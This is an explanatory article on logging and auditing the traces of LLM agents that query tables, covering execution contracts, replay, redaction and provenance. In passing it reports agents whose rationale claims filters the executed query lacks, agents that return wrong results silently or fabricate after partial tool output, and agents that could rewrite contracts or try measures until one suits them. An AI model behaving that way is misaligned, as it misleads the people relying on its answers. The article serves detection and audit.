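# Recording and checking the work of AI agents that run code or queries over tables

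## What a data agent does and what its trace can show

A data agent is a language model that answers questions about structured data by writing programs and reading their results. For example, a sales manager types a question in plain English, and the agent writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, or a short script in Python. Other software runs the code on the company's tables. The agent then turns the output into a sentence, which is often all the manager sees.

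A trace is everything the system keeps from one run, including the model's text, its programs, the outputs of its tools and the final answer. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) points out that the people who use these answers, such as compliance reviewers, often cannot reconstruct the query themselves, so they depend on a record that someone can inspect. *Toward Real-World Table Agents* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists "executable reasoning with traceability" as one of five core competencies of agents that work on tables. However, *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 45 systems and found that over 90% lacked explicit mechanisms for trust and safety, a category that includes auditability.

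### Tables, joins and aggregates

The *Concepts* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, defines a table as a named collection of rows. Every row has the same named columns, and each column holds one type of data. For example, a company might have four customers and five payments, all from the third quarter of 2026.

The customers table:

| customer_id | region | account_type |
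|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | paid |
| 2 | North | paid |
| 3 | South | paid |
| 4 | South | trial |

The payments table:

| payment_id | customer_id | amount |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 1 | 100 |
| P2 | 1 | 100 |
| P3 | 2 | 100 |
| P4 | 3 | 240 |
| P5 | 4 | 20 |

A third table, contacts, lists the people to call at each customer, with three for customer 1 and one for each of the others. The manager asks which region had the highest revenue per customer, excluding trial accounts.

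The query has to join the payments table, which has the amounts, to the customers table, which has the regions. PostgreSQL's *Joins Between Tables* explains that a join combines rows from one table with rows from another, using an expression that specifies which rows to pair. Here, the customer numbers in the two rows must be equal. Customer 1 made two payments, so that customer appears in two rows of the joined table. An inner join drops any row that has no match. A left outer join keeps every row of the left table at least once, and fills the right table's columns with nulls (empty values) when there is no match.

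The query then has to reduce the joined rows to one figure per region. Aggregate functions such as SUM and COUNT compute a single result from many rows, and GROUP BY makes them do so once per group. According to PostgreSQL's *Aggregate Functions*, a WHERE condition selects rows before the database forms groups and computes aggregates, while a HAVING condition selects groups after that. The trial exclusion belongs in WHERE, because once the groups exist, customer 4's payment is already included in South's total.

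A correct query is:

```sql
SELECT c.region,
       COALESCE(SUM(p.amount), 0) / COUNT(DISTINCT c.customer_id)
         AS revenue_per_customer
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.account_type <> 'trial'
GROUP BY c.region
ORDER BY revenue_per_customer DESC;
```

PostgreSQL's *Table Expressions* describes the clauses from FROM onward as a pipeline, each one transforming the table that the previous one produced. The join gives five rows, one per payment. WHERE removes the row of customer 4. GROUP BY puts three of the remaining rows in North and one in South, and SUM gives 300 and 240. COUNT(DISTINCT ...) finds two customers in North and one in South; a plain row count would find three in North, because customer 1 takes up two rows. The result:

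| region | revenue_per_customer |
|---|---|
| South | 240 |
| North | 150 |

So the answer is South. The contacts table has no part in it, and the query leaves it out.

Some choices in this query don't affect the result for these five payments but could affect it for other data. The left join counts a paid-account customer who bought nothing, whereas an inner join would drop that customer and raise the region's average. COALESCE turns the empty total of a region without payments into zero. The query has no date condition because the question doesn't specify a period. If the manager had asked about only the third quarter and the table also held older payments, the placement of the date condition would matter. In the ON clause, it would apply before the join and leave every customer in the count. In WHERE, it would apply after the join and drop customers who paid nothing that quarter, changing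 the denominator without any warning.

### The loop of writing, running and reading

An agent rarely produces such a query in one go. It might first ask for the names of the tables and columns, look at a few rows, write a query with a misspelled column name, get an error back, fix the name, run the query again and then answer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists*, put this loop into a formula:

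A(T, D₀, E, M) → ((a₁, o₁, D₁), (a₂, o₂, D₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ, Dₙ), R)

The left side contains the task T, the initial state of the data D₀, the environment E in which programs run, and the language model M. On the right, each aᵢ is an action such as running a query, oᵢ is the observation that comes back, and Dᵢ is the state of the data afterwards. R is the final product, here the sentence about South. The model chooses each action based on all the earlier steps. For a question that only reads the data, the Dᵢ should all be the same. Zhou and colleagues define the observation as a partial view of the data state, so the model works from whatever the tool prints, which may be much less than the database holds.

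The split between a model that writes programs and software that executes them took shape in 2022 and 2023. Until then, the usual method was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model wrote out its reasoning and did the arithmetic in the same text. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) had the model write a Python program for the Python interpreter to run. This raised the share of GSM8K grade-school word problems that OpenAI's Codex model solved from 65.6% to 72.0%. When they replaced one number in each problem with a random integer of up to seven digits, chain-of-thought fell to 23.1%, while PAL still solved 61.2%. In 16 of 25 cases they examined, the written reasoning was nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so the errors came mainly from the arithmetic.

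Having the model write code also improved its answers to questions about tables. In *Binding Language Models in Symbolic Languages* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2022), Codex got 48.7% of the WikiTableQuestions test set right when it answered directly and 61.1% when it wrote SQL. In *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022), writing programs raised Codex's score on FinQA, a set of questions over financial tables and text, from 40.4% to 64.5%, and GPT-4's from 58.2% to 74.0%. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) contributed the loop, a prompt format in which the model alternates between thoughts, actions and observations.

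These models are long out of date, but one of the old error analyses still describes the auditor's problem well. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures that remained on TAT-QA, another financial dataset, after the interpreter had taken over the calculation. The program used wrong values in 47% of them, wrong logic in 33%, and both in 15%. They judged the other 5% to be correct after all. Arithmetic slips were no longer among the causes, but an interpreter can still add up the wrong column if the program selects it.

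### The four parts of a trace

| Part | Who writes it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | the model | "I will leave out trial accounts and divide revenue by the number of customers." |
| Program | the model | the SQL query |
| Execution record | the software that runs the program | the query as the database received it, its status, the two rows it returned |
| Final answer | the model | "South had the highest revenue per customer, at 240." |

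The rationale is the part in which the model states in words what it is doing and why. It is the easiest part to read but the weakest evidence. Yao and colleagues note that a thought, unlike an action, has no effect on the environment and brings back no observation, so nothing outside the model contradicts a false one. Dutta and Moharir describe a case in which the agent writes in its rationale that it excluded trial accounts, but the query that ran includes them. Without the WHERE line in the query above, South's figure would be 260 divided by 2, or 130, and North would win instead with 150, but the rationale in the table could stay the same.

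The program is stronger evidence, because the database or interpreter does what the program specifies regardless of what the model wrote around it. Comments inside the program are an exception and belong with the rationale, since a comment that reads "exclude trials" doesn't exclude anyone. In PAL, the model wrote its natural-language steps as Python comments so that the interpreter would ignore them.

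An auditor needs the execution record, which the running software writes, because a program alone does not prove that anything ran. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) presents RADAR, a runtime that creates such a record for every operation, with the operation's arguments, the inputs that the agent declared and the resulting observations. For an SQL query, the observations include the result's columns, the number of rows and the rows visible to the model. The runtime observes the row count itself but only copies down the arguments and declared inputs, which the model chose.

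Some systems also have the agent fill in an execution contract, a structured statement of the tables, filters, joins, measures and assumptions it commits to using for the question. The model writes both the contract and the rationale, but software can compare the contract with the program much more easily.

### Five questions for an auditor

Someone who checks a run, whether an outside auditor or the person who built the agent, can put five questions to the trace:

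1. Did the code run?
2. Was the data complete?
3. Does the program compute what the user asked?
4. Does the answer follow from the result?
5. Would a rerun agree?

Dutta and Moharir address much of this with seven properties of a sound trace: explicit, executable, schema-valid (its tables and columns exist), operator-faithful (its operations match the request), replayable, answer-consistent and auditable. They state that these properties do not certify that the underlying data are complete, which is why completeness needs a separate question.

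Checking whether the code ran is the most mechanical of the five. The auditor looks in the execution record for the program, its exit status and its output. A number in the final answer that no execution produced is an immediate warning. Code can run successfully and still produce a wrong result. Yan and colleagues examined 580 runs, across three benchmarks, in which the agent DS-STAR scored zero. In 405 of them, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result without reporting any failure.

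It is harder to tell from the trace whether the data is complete. Suppose the export that fills the payments table stopped after P3. The correct query would still run without an error and return 150 for North and 0 for South. The zero might make a careful reader suspicious, but in a table with thousands of customers the missing payments would probably go unnoticed. A tool can also misreport how much it has returned. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an audit of a research assistant for an archive of 17,807 documents. Its date search fetched at most 20 results and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", even for 1920, a year with 4,772 matches. An execution record that stores only the text shown to the model would preserve the misleading count. Partial results are also more dangerous than denials of access. In the tests in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), they led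 agents to fabricate answers far more often, because a permission error is hard to mistake for real data.

An execution record can't show whether the program computes what the user asked, so the auditor has to read the program against the question. For a question almost identical to the manager's, Dutta and Moharir list several possible mistakes, which are using total revenue instead of average revenue, leaving in trial accounts, using sales offices instead of customer regions, using the calendar quarter instead of the fiscal one, and joining on customers' names instead of their numbers. On the example data, the first mistake alone reverses the answer, since North's total is 300 and South's is 240. Leaving out the query's WHERE line is just as bad, and the query would still pass on the other four questions.

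Checking the step from result to answer requires no knowledge of the database. The auditor compares the rows in the execution record with the model's sentence, looking for a swapped region or a figure that appears nowhere in the output. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models still cite table values incorrectly or omit them even when they understand the table's structure. Comparing two rows takes a second, but a summary of several hundred rows has many more places where a figure could be wrong, so the auditor will want software to do the matching.

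A rerun, or replay, means running the recorded program again on the same snapshot, a fixed and identified state of the data, and comparing the results. Without the snapshot, the results can differ even when neither run contains a mistake. Suppose customer 2 pays another 200 in October 2026. The query has no date condition, so on the live table it now gives North 500 / 2 = 250, and North overtakes South. Dutta and Moharir name two other reasons why a rerun may not reproduce a result: hidden state and unlogged tool output. Row order can also differ between runs, because SQL guarantees no order unless the query specifies one, so a comparison should ignore order unless the question depends on it. A wrong program replayed on the same snapshot will normally return the same wrong answer.

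## Deciding what the agent must record

An auditor can check only what the system kept, so the agent's builder has to decide before the first run what to record in the trace. The seven properties that Dutta and Moharir require of a trace can serve as a checklist. Each exposes a particular failure, illustrated here with the manager's question about revenue per customer.

| Property | What the trace must provide | A failure it exposes |
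|---|---|---|
| Explicit | the measure, grouping, filters, period and join behind the answer | The trace contains "South, 240" but no sign of whether 240 is a total or an average. |
| Executable | a query, program or structured plan that software can run or check | The system kept only the rationale. |
| Schema-valid | only tables and columns that exist | The query groups by sales_region, but the column's name is region. |
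| Operator-faithful | the operations that the request calls for | The query ranks regions by total revenue. |
| Replayable | enough detail to get the same result from the same snapshot and software | The trace includes the query but not the state of the payments table. |
| Answer-consistent | a final answer that follows from the result | The query returns South first, but the sentence names North. |
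| Auditable | the computation, assumptions and failures in a form that a reviewer can inspect | The system stored only the final sentence. |

Software can test several of these properties automatically, for example by running the query and looking up the column names. Operator faithfulness is harder to test because the request is in English. Dutta and Moharir could score it in their experiment because the benchmark supplied a reference query for every question, but a company's agent has no reference query for a new question. An execution contract partly makes up for this, because software can compare the query with the contract.

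### An execution contract for the manager's question

Dutta and Moharir's example contract has four blocks: intent, schema, plan and verification. The version below follows that layout and adds the type of join, the assumptions and the rule for turning the result into the answer.

```json
{
  "intent": {
    "task": "top region by revenue per customer",
    "population": "customers without trial accounts",
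    "period": "all payments in the table"
  },
  "schema": {
    "tables": ["customers", "payments"],
    "join": {
      "type": "left",
      "left": "customers.customer_id",
      "right": "payments.customer_id",
      "matches": "one customer to many payments"
    },
    "filters": ["customers.account_type <> 'trial'"],
    "group_by": "customers.region",
    "metric": {
      "numerator": "SUM(payments.amount), or 0 if none",
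      "denominator": "COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer_id)"
    }
  },
  "plan": ["join", "filter", "group_by", "compute_metric", "sort_desc"],
  "answer": "region in the first row",
  "assumptions": [
    "revenue is the sum of payments.amount",
    "a customer who paid nothing still counts",
    "the question names no period, so the query applies none"
  ],
  "verification": "pending"
}
```

A program can check most of these clauses against the database, the query or the result:

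| Clause | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| tables, join keys, group_by | Look up each name in the schema and find it in the query. |
| matches | Confirm that no customer number occurs twice in customers. |
| filters | Find the condition in the query, and confirm that 'trial' occurs in the column. |
| metric | Compare both expressions with those in the query. |
| answer | Compare the first row with the region named in the sentence. |
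| intent, assumptions | None; a person has to read them. |

The clauses in the last row can be wrong even when every check passes. If the finance team subtracts refunds from revenue, for example, the contract's definition is wrong, and any query that follows it is wrong too. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026), which describes an agent for road-crash data, acknowledges the same limit. The agent's validator rejects malformed queries and queries that would change the data, but it can't check whether a query performs the intended analysis.

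A contract can also declare what each step returns. Zhang (2026), in *No Trace, No Claim*, describes TGMS, a database system in which the model plans with 13 fixed operations and a verifier checks each plan before it runs. In the first live test, every plan passed the checks on its inputs, but none ran successfully because they referred to result fields that didn't exist, such as "count" where the operation returned "rows_total". Zhang then made every operation declare its result fields so that plans could be checked against them. With a small model, the rate of successful execution was 55% with this check and 23% without it. However, a fixed list of operations limits what people can ask. Four students who hadn't seen the list wrote 110 questions, and TGMS could express only 10 of them. It most often lacked grouped or distinct aggregation, and the manager's question needs both.

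In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), the contract also specifies whether each step's output should have as many rows as its input, fewer, more or any number. Suppose the agent joins the contacts table to the five rows that combine payments and customers. The output has nine rows, because each of customer 1's two payments matches three contacts. A clause that requires the same number of rows would catch this increase, which is too small to trigger the system's general warning for row growth, set at 500%.

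### Committing to a plan before seeing the data

Dutta and Moharir also propose the Isolation Principle, which says that by default the agent should specify its computation before it sees any data values. It may first read the question, the schema, descriptions of the data and the access policy. The rule is meant to stop an agent with a vague plan from filling in the details afterwards to suit a result. For example, an agent that hasn't settled on a measure might add up the payments by region, see that North is ahead, and then write a plan as if it had always intended to measure total revenue.

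This is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it. They compared writing SQL directly, writing a prose summary first and writing a contract first. They didn't vary when the model could see data values, and a direct test would have to vary only that.

Applying the rule strictly would cause new errors. Suppose the agent has never seen the account_type column and writes 'Trial' with a capital letter. PostgreSQL treats 'Trial' and 'trial' as different values, so the filter removes nobody and North wins, just as it does without the filter, even though the query matches the contract.

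Many agents that write SQL therefore look at the data first. *APEX-SQL* (2026) runs exploratory queries to learn formats and the distribution of values. *DIVER* (2026) gives the model tools that test whether a value occurs in a column, list up to 20 distinct values and look for nulls. *ProSPy* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) profiles every column automatically. It correctly answered 54.5% of 110 questions about large company databases, and its accuracy fell by 6.4 percentage points without the profiles.

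Dutta and Moharir allow exceptions for exploratory summaries, profiling, outlier detection, deduplication and thresholds that depend on the data. In these cases, the contract should record why the agent needed the values, what access it received and how the plan changed.

*GateLens* (Gholamzadeh Khoee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise that would suit the manager's question. The schema given to the model lists all of a column's values if only a few are distinct, and otherwise gives only their format. The agent could then see 'paid' and 'trial' but no amounts, so it could write the filter without being shown which region was ahead.

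For security, *SPA* (2026) fixes the plan in advance so that software can work out where information will flow before anything runs. If a tool fails, SPA ends the query instead of revising the plan. That would be inconvenient for an analyst, since one misspelled column name could end the run. An agent that may revise its plan should record every version. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) describes an evaluation that scores how well an agent followed its initial plan and any later ones, so the trace must include them all.

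### Prose, contracts, algebra and chains of queries

A recorded plan helps an auditor distinguish a wrong plan from a correct plan that the agent implemented badly. The benchmark *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026) separates these two failures and has another class for correct plans applied to the wrong data. The form of the plan affects how easily an auditor can tell these failures apart.

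Free text is the easiest form to read, but "divide revenue by the number of customers in each region" doesn't specify whether to count customers who paid nothing. Software also can't reliably compare such a sentence with a query. A contract has a field for each such choice, but it is awkward when an analysis needs several queries that build on each other.

Relational algebra, the mathematical notation on which SQL rests, describes an analysis as a sequence of operations on tables. In the plan below, σ selects rows, ⟕ is a left join, γ groups and aggregates, and π produces the final columns:

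```
C      ← σ account_type ≠ 'trial' (customers)
J      ← C ⟕ payments, on customer_id
G      ← γ region; revenue = SUM(amount), n = COUNT(DISTINCT customer_id) (J)
Result ← π region, revenue / n (G)
```

GateLens uses such plans to analyse test results for vehicle software. One agent translates the question into relational algebra, another translates the algebra into Python, and neither receives the test data. Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues compared it with the company's earlier system, which relied on chain-of-thought prompting, worked examples and agreement among several sampled answers. Both used GPT-4o, now an old model. On 50 questions that the researchers designed with engineers, GateLens had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 100%, compared with 84.6% for the earlier system. On 244 real questions from the company's logs, GateLens scored 83.5% and the earlier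 system 70.6%. When the researchers removed the algebra step, performance on the hardest designed questions fell by more than 27%, but there were only six such questions.

The notation seems to help only a model that can write it well. With the weaker Llama 3.1 70B, GateLens scored 63.5% on the designed questions, while the older method scored 80.3%. The company is running a pilot with 60 to 80 users and reports that release analyses take over 80% less time, including the time engineers spend on verification. When a result disagrees with an existing dashboard, engineers can look for the faulty step in the plan.

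One of the failures shows that a formal plan can still be ambiguous. A user asked for the latest baseline (software version) on a particular truck, and the program returned the same value 132 times. In textbook relational algebra, a table is a set and can't contain the same row twice, so the plan's last step should leave one row, but the Python code kept the duplicates. Gholamzadeh Khoee and colleagues call the plan correct and the code wrong in one place, but elsewhere they fault the plan for omitting a step that removes duplicates. The same problem can arise in the manager's data, where customer 1 made two payments of 100. If a plan keeps only the customer number and the amount before adding up, the textbook rule merges the two payments, and North's average falls from 150 to 100. The builder therefore has to specify whether a plan keeps or removes duplicate rows.

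A chain of small named queries avoids a separate notation. The agent saves the result of each step as a table, and the next step reads from it:

```sql
CREATE TEMP TABLE paid_customers AS
SELECT customer_id, region
FROM customers
WHERE account_type <> 'trial';

CREATE TEMP TABLE customer_revenue AS
SELECT c.customer_id, c.region,
       COALESCE(SUM(p.amount), 0) AS revenue
FROM paid_customers AS c
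LEFT JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
GROUP BY c.customer_id, c.region;

SELECT region, SUM(revenue) / COUNT(*) AS revenue_per_customer
FROM customer_revenue
GROUP BY region
ORDER BY revenue_per_customer DESC;
```

The customer_revenue table has three rows:

| customer_id | region | revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | North | 200 |
| 2 | North | 100 |
| 3 | South | 240 |

A reviewer can see at a glance that the trial customer is gone and that nobody appears twice, without reading the SQL.

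In *Interpretable LLM-based Table Question Answering*, Nguyen, Brugere and colleagues (2024) tested whether such chains help readers. Their method, Plan-of-SQLs, writes a plan in plain language, with at most one condition per step, and turns each step into a query. They showed 32 computer science students an explanation without the model's answer and asked them to predict the answer. The students predicted correctly 93.0% of the time with the chain and 83.7% with a single SQL query. This measures how readable the explanation is, but a readable chain can still be wrong.

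In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini judged from the explanation whether an answer was correct, with 76.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 68.0% without the plain-language plan and to 64.2% when a model, rather than SQL, transformed the tables. Allowing several conditions per step made almost no difference, so the benefit came mainly from the plan and from real execution. When a query failed, the model answered directly, as it did for 13.6% of questions on one benchmark. A trace should mark such answers because no query supports them.

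*Demonstration of BobFlow* (Bai, Huang and Li, 2026) describes a system that stores the plan as a graph of operations, saves the result of each operation, and creates a new version after every action. In the paper's example, an analyst wants average film ratings by genre and notices missing values in the output. The saved result of the join shows that about 20% of its records have no rating, and that a later step silently drops them. The analyst asks for zeros instead, and the agent branches off from the earlier version while the old one remains available. This change lowers the averages by 0.6. On 104 data science tasks, BobFlow solved 79.1% with GPT-5.2, compared with 68.3% for an agent that wrote scripts, and cost 12.6% less per task.

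Yang and colleagues warn that an error in a saved intermediate table can carry into later analysis, so a reviewer should check the earliest tables first.

### What the surrounding software must log

For the execution record, the software that runs the queries has to log at least the following:

- **The exact query text**, with all parameters filled in, and the time it ran. A summary could omit the condition that matters.
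- **The snapshot.** The trace needs an identifier for the state of the data, and someone has to preserve that state. Zhang points out that software around the database can't recover a state that the database has overwritten.
- **The database engine, its version and its settings.** If the amounts are integers and North's total is 301, PostgreSQL divides by two customers and returns 150, while MySQL, another database system, returns 150.5.
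- **Row counts**, both for the full result and for the part the model saw. In one TGMS run, the model received 100 of 343 rows and reported 100 accounts. The error is obvious once both numbers are in the record.
- **Errors and warnings**, in full.
- **Abandoned attempts.** If the agent ran four queries and reported only the last, the auditor needs the other three to see whether it kept changing the measure until it liked the result.

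Zhang also stores a digest of each result, a short fingerprint computed from the content. Anyone who replays the work later can compare digests to check whether the result is the same.

Builders can use an existing format for these records. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) wraps each of the agent's functions in code that writes one event before the call and another when it completes or fails, so an attempt that crashes still leaves a record. The software adds these events to a file without changing earlier lines. It records database calls as "spans", timed records of single operations, in OpenTelemetry, a widely used open standard for tracing software. Each span includes the structure of the SQL query and the row count. However, the events contain only summaries of arguments and results, so a data agent would need a separate field for the exact query. AlSayyad and colleagues describe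 the overhead as low but report no measurements.

OpenTelemetry's *gen ai* page defines fields for the identifier, arguments and result of an AI agent's tool call, which could hold a query and its output. But OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* make the message history, which includes tool results, an opt-in field. A builder who relies on the defaults may discover during an audit that the rows the model read are missing. The fields are also still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* have the status "Development", so it's sensible to store the format version with each trace.

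An append-only file offers limited protection because anyone with access to the disk can still edit it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and tracing what agents do, and finds little reporting of tamper-evident traces, which make later changes detectable. It also lists a unified format as an open problem.

### Storage, sensitive values and contradictory contracts

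Saving every intermediate table takes space. BobFlow limits this by keeping pointers to the results in each version and recomputing only the operations that changed. For very large results, a builder could keep just the digest and the row count, which show whether a replay matches but not which rows differ.

Sensitive values are a bigger problem. Dutta and Moharir recommend access controls, retention limits, redaction and audit logging for traces, and advise against storing unrestricted copies of the data. But redaction can remove the evidence and still leave people identifiable. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built three artificial workflows, introduced faults such as returning the wrong customer's records, and exported the traces under 15 privacy policies. One program tried to repair each fault using the exported trace, and another tried to use the trace to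 identify the customer among 32 candidates.

With unredacted traces, the output was correct after the repair step in all 210 faulty runs. With ordinary pattern-based redaction, it was correct in only 140, because the repair program could no longer check whether the records belonged to the right customer. The attack still identified the customer in 225 of 240 runs, using details the redaction had missed, such as encoded e-mail addresses.

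Two other kinds of export preserved all 210 correct outputs and prevented this attack. One gives the result of the comparison, such as "no row belongs to the requested customer", without the identities. The other replaces each identity with a pseudonym that stays the same within a run but changes between runs. The attack searched only for the kinds of identifiers that the pseudonyms covered, so a stronger attack might still succeed.

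Row counts leaked information under every policy. An attacker who knew how many rows each customer had could identify the customer in 97 of the 240 runs. In the manager's database, customer 1 is the only one with two payments, so a row count of 2 identifies that customer. Removing seven count fields stopped the attack without harming the repairs, but auditors need row counts to notice missing or duplicated data. A company could keep the counts in its internal trace and remove them from copies it shares.

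*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a benchmark for locating agents' failures, suggests replacing sensitive inputs and outputs with hashes or redacted versions. Hashes hide little when there are few possible values, such as "North" and "South", because anyone can hash each value and compare the results. Redaction during the run can also hurt the agent's performance. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) replaced private details in coding agents' transcripts with placeholders that keep each item's type, and task success stayed close to the level with unredacted transcripts. Generic redaction reduced it to 2.5%. The analysis may also be confidential. *RedAct* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) showed that outsiders can recover private formulas and thresholds from raw traces, and that selectively rewriting the traces can prevent this while preserving the evidence for an audit.

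The model writes both the contract and the query, and the two may disagree. Dutta and Moharir found missing filters and other mismatches even when the agent had written the contract first. Software can catch many of these before the manager sees an answer. In TGMS, checking a plan typically takes 4.1 milliseconds and checking the answer's claims takes 3.3, compared with almost two minutes for a whole task. Enforcing the checks does mean losing some answers. When TGMS only noted failures, 21 of 220 answers contained a claim that the recorded results didn't support. When it removed such claims, 199 answers remained, none of which contained an unsupported claim, and overall accuracy fell by one percentage point.

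Some mismatches are false alarms. The chain of queries above divides by COUNT(\*), while the contract specifies COUNT(DISTINCT customers.customer_id). Both give the same number, because customer_revenue has one row per customer, but a simple checker would report a contradiction. A mismatch should therefore prompt a review rather than count as proof of an error. If the agent is allowed to fix a mismatch itself, it might change the contract to fit a wrong query. The software should save every version of the contract with a timestamp, so that an auditor can see whether the agent wrote each clause before or after it ran the query.

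## Linking each stated number to the rows and code behind it

With a contract and an execution record, an auditor knows which query ran and what it returned. To check a figure such as South's 240, the auditor also needs its provenance, meaning the source rows and the operations that produced it. Database researchers worked out how to trace the results of single queries long before language models wrote them, and their methods can reveal that a total wrongly includes a trial customer's payment. For a data agent, the record also needs to link the computed value to the sentence that the manager reads.

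### Why, where and how

Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001), in *Why and Where*, distinguished the rows that explain why a result exists from the place where the query found a particular value. Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, added a notation for how the query combined the rows. A query simpler than the manager's is enough to show all three. It lists every region with at least one payment, from any kind of customer:

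```sql
SELECT DISTINCT c.region
FROM customers AS c
JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id;
```

If C1 to C4 stand for the four customer rows and P1 to P5 for the payments, the result row "North" has this provenance:

| Kind | Question | Provenance of "North" |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Which sets of rows are each enough to produce this result row? | {C1, P1}, {C1, P2}, {C2, P3} |
| Where | From which cells did the query copy the value? | the region cells of C1 and C2 |
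| How | How did the query combine the rows? | C1·P1 + C1·P2 + C2·P3 |

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, call each set in the first row of the table a witness. Lineage, an older notion, merges the witnesses into a single set, {C1, C2, P1, P2, P3}, which no longer shows that any one of the three payments would have put North on the list. Where-provenance applies only to values that the query copies. It doesn't link South's 240 to P4, even though P4's amount is also 240, because the manager's query calculates South's value with a sum and a division.

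In the polynomial, a multiplication sign connects rows that the query used together, and a plus sign separates alternative derivations. A filter multiplies a row by 1 if the row passes and by 0 if it doesn't. South's polynomial is C3·P4 + C4·P5, and excluding trial accounts reduces it to C3·P4. A coefficient counts derivations that use the same rows the same number of times, and an exponent counts how many times a derivation uses a row. In an example from Green and colleagues, a result has the polynomial 2s² + rs. Two of its three derivations use row s twice, and the third uses rows r and s once each.

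An auditor can get different information from the same polynomial by substituting values for the rows. Replacing every row with 1 counts the derivations, which gives 3 for North. Replacing a row with 0 deletes it. Without C1, North's polynomial still has the term C2·P3, so North stays on the list. The values can also be security levels, with multiplication taking the stricter level and addition the more lenient one. Green and colleagues proved that substituting values into the polynomial always gives the same result as running the query on data annotated with those values. Their proof covers selections, projections, joins, unions and renaming, but not sums, which the manager's question needs.

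### The omitted trial filter

Deleting a row changes any total that includes it. Storing a separate total for every possible set of deleted rows would take up to 2ⁿ entries for n rows. Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen (2011), in *Provenance for Aggregate Queries*, avoid this by attaching provenance to each value inside the sum. They write ⊗ between the rows and the value those rows contribute.

Suppose the agent leaves out the WHERE line of the manager's query. South's revenue and number of customers are then:

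```
revenue(South)   = C3·P4 ⊗ 240 + C4·P5 ⊗ 20
customers(South) = C3 ⊗ 1 + C4 ⊗ 1
```

The count is this simple because the left join keeps every customer. With all rows included, South's average is 260 / 2 = 130, below North's 150. But C4 appears in both South's sum and its count, and an auditor who looks up customer 4 will find a trial account. Setting C4 to 0 changes the sum to 240 and the count to 1, so South's average becomes 240, which puts it ahead of North again. The auditor has found the error and measured its effect without writing a corrected query.

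The word "highest" implies a comparison between two computed figures, so the answer also depends on North's rows, even though none of them is in South's provenance. An auditor who traces only South's figure would miss an error that had lowered North's. Amsterdamer and colleagues keep such comparisons as unevaluated conditions until someone assigns values to the rows. Software came much later, and *Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (2026) presents the first complete implementation for queries that select on aggregate values.

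Ordinary database systems don't produce these polynomials on their own, but *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting* (2025) describes how to obtain them by rewriting the query. An auditor can do a rough version by hand. It is enough to take the recorded query, remove the grouping and the aggregates, and select the identifiers instead:

```sql
SELECT c.region, c.customer_id, c.account_type,
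       p.payment_id, p.amount
FROM customers AS c
LEFT JOIN payments AS p ON p.customer_id = c.customer_id
ORDER BY c.region, p.payment_id;
```

| region | customer_id | account_type | payment_id | amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1 | paid | P1 | 100 |
| North | 1 | paid | P2 | 100 |
| North | 2 | paid | P3 | 100 |
| South | 3 | paid | P4 | 240 |
| South | 4 | trial | P5 | 20 |

The mistake is visible in the last row. A list like this would also show join fan-out, because P1 would appear three times if the query had joined the contacts table. When a total covers a million payments, nobody can read the whole list, but the auditor can count its rows by account type.

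Provenance describes the query that ran, even if that query was wrong, so someone still has to know that trial accounts don't belong in the result. Provenance can also differ between two correct queries. Cheney and colleagues show that when two tables are joined on a column, copying that column from one table rather than the other returns the same values with different where-provenance, the record of which cell each value was copied from. Minimal witnesses, the sets of input rows that produce a result row and from which no row can be removed, are the same for all equivalent queries, so they are a better basis for comparing two runs.

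Asking a model which data it used is not a reliable substitute for recording the link. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) tested this for questions about text by having a model name the sentences behind its answer, then asking it the same question with only those sentences. Roughly half the time, the model did not reproduce its answer.

### From variables to claims

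Database provenance ends at the query's result, but an agent may then combine several results in Python, round them and describe them in words. *VeriGraph* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the agent build a graph of these steps while it works. Data nodes are the input tables and the Python variables computed from them, and claim nodes are sentences. Edges run from data to data for a computation, from data to a claim when a sentence reports a value, and from claim to claim when the agent draws a conclusion.

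For the manager's question, the agent's code could look like this:

```python
paid = customers[customers["account_type"] != "trial"]
joined = paid.merge(payments, on="customer_id", how="left")
revenue = joined.groupby("region")["amount"].sum()
n_customers = paid.groupby("region")["customer_id"].nunique()
average = revenue / n_customers
north, south = average["North"], average["South"]

north_claim = bind("North's revenue per customer, "
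                   "without trials, is {x}", x=north)
south_claim = bind("South's revenue per customer, "
                   "without trials, is {x}", x=south)

# next turn, once both claims exist
answer = infer(
    premises=[north_claim, south_claim],
    conclusion="South had the highest revenue per customer.",
    reasoning="240 is more than 150.")
submit_answer(answer)
```

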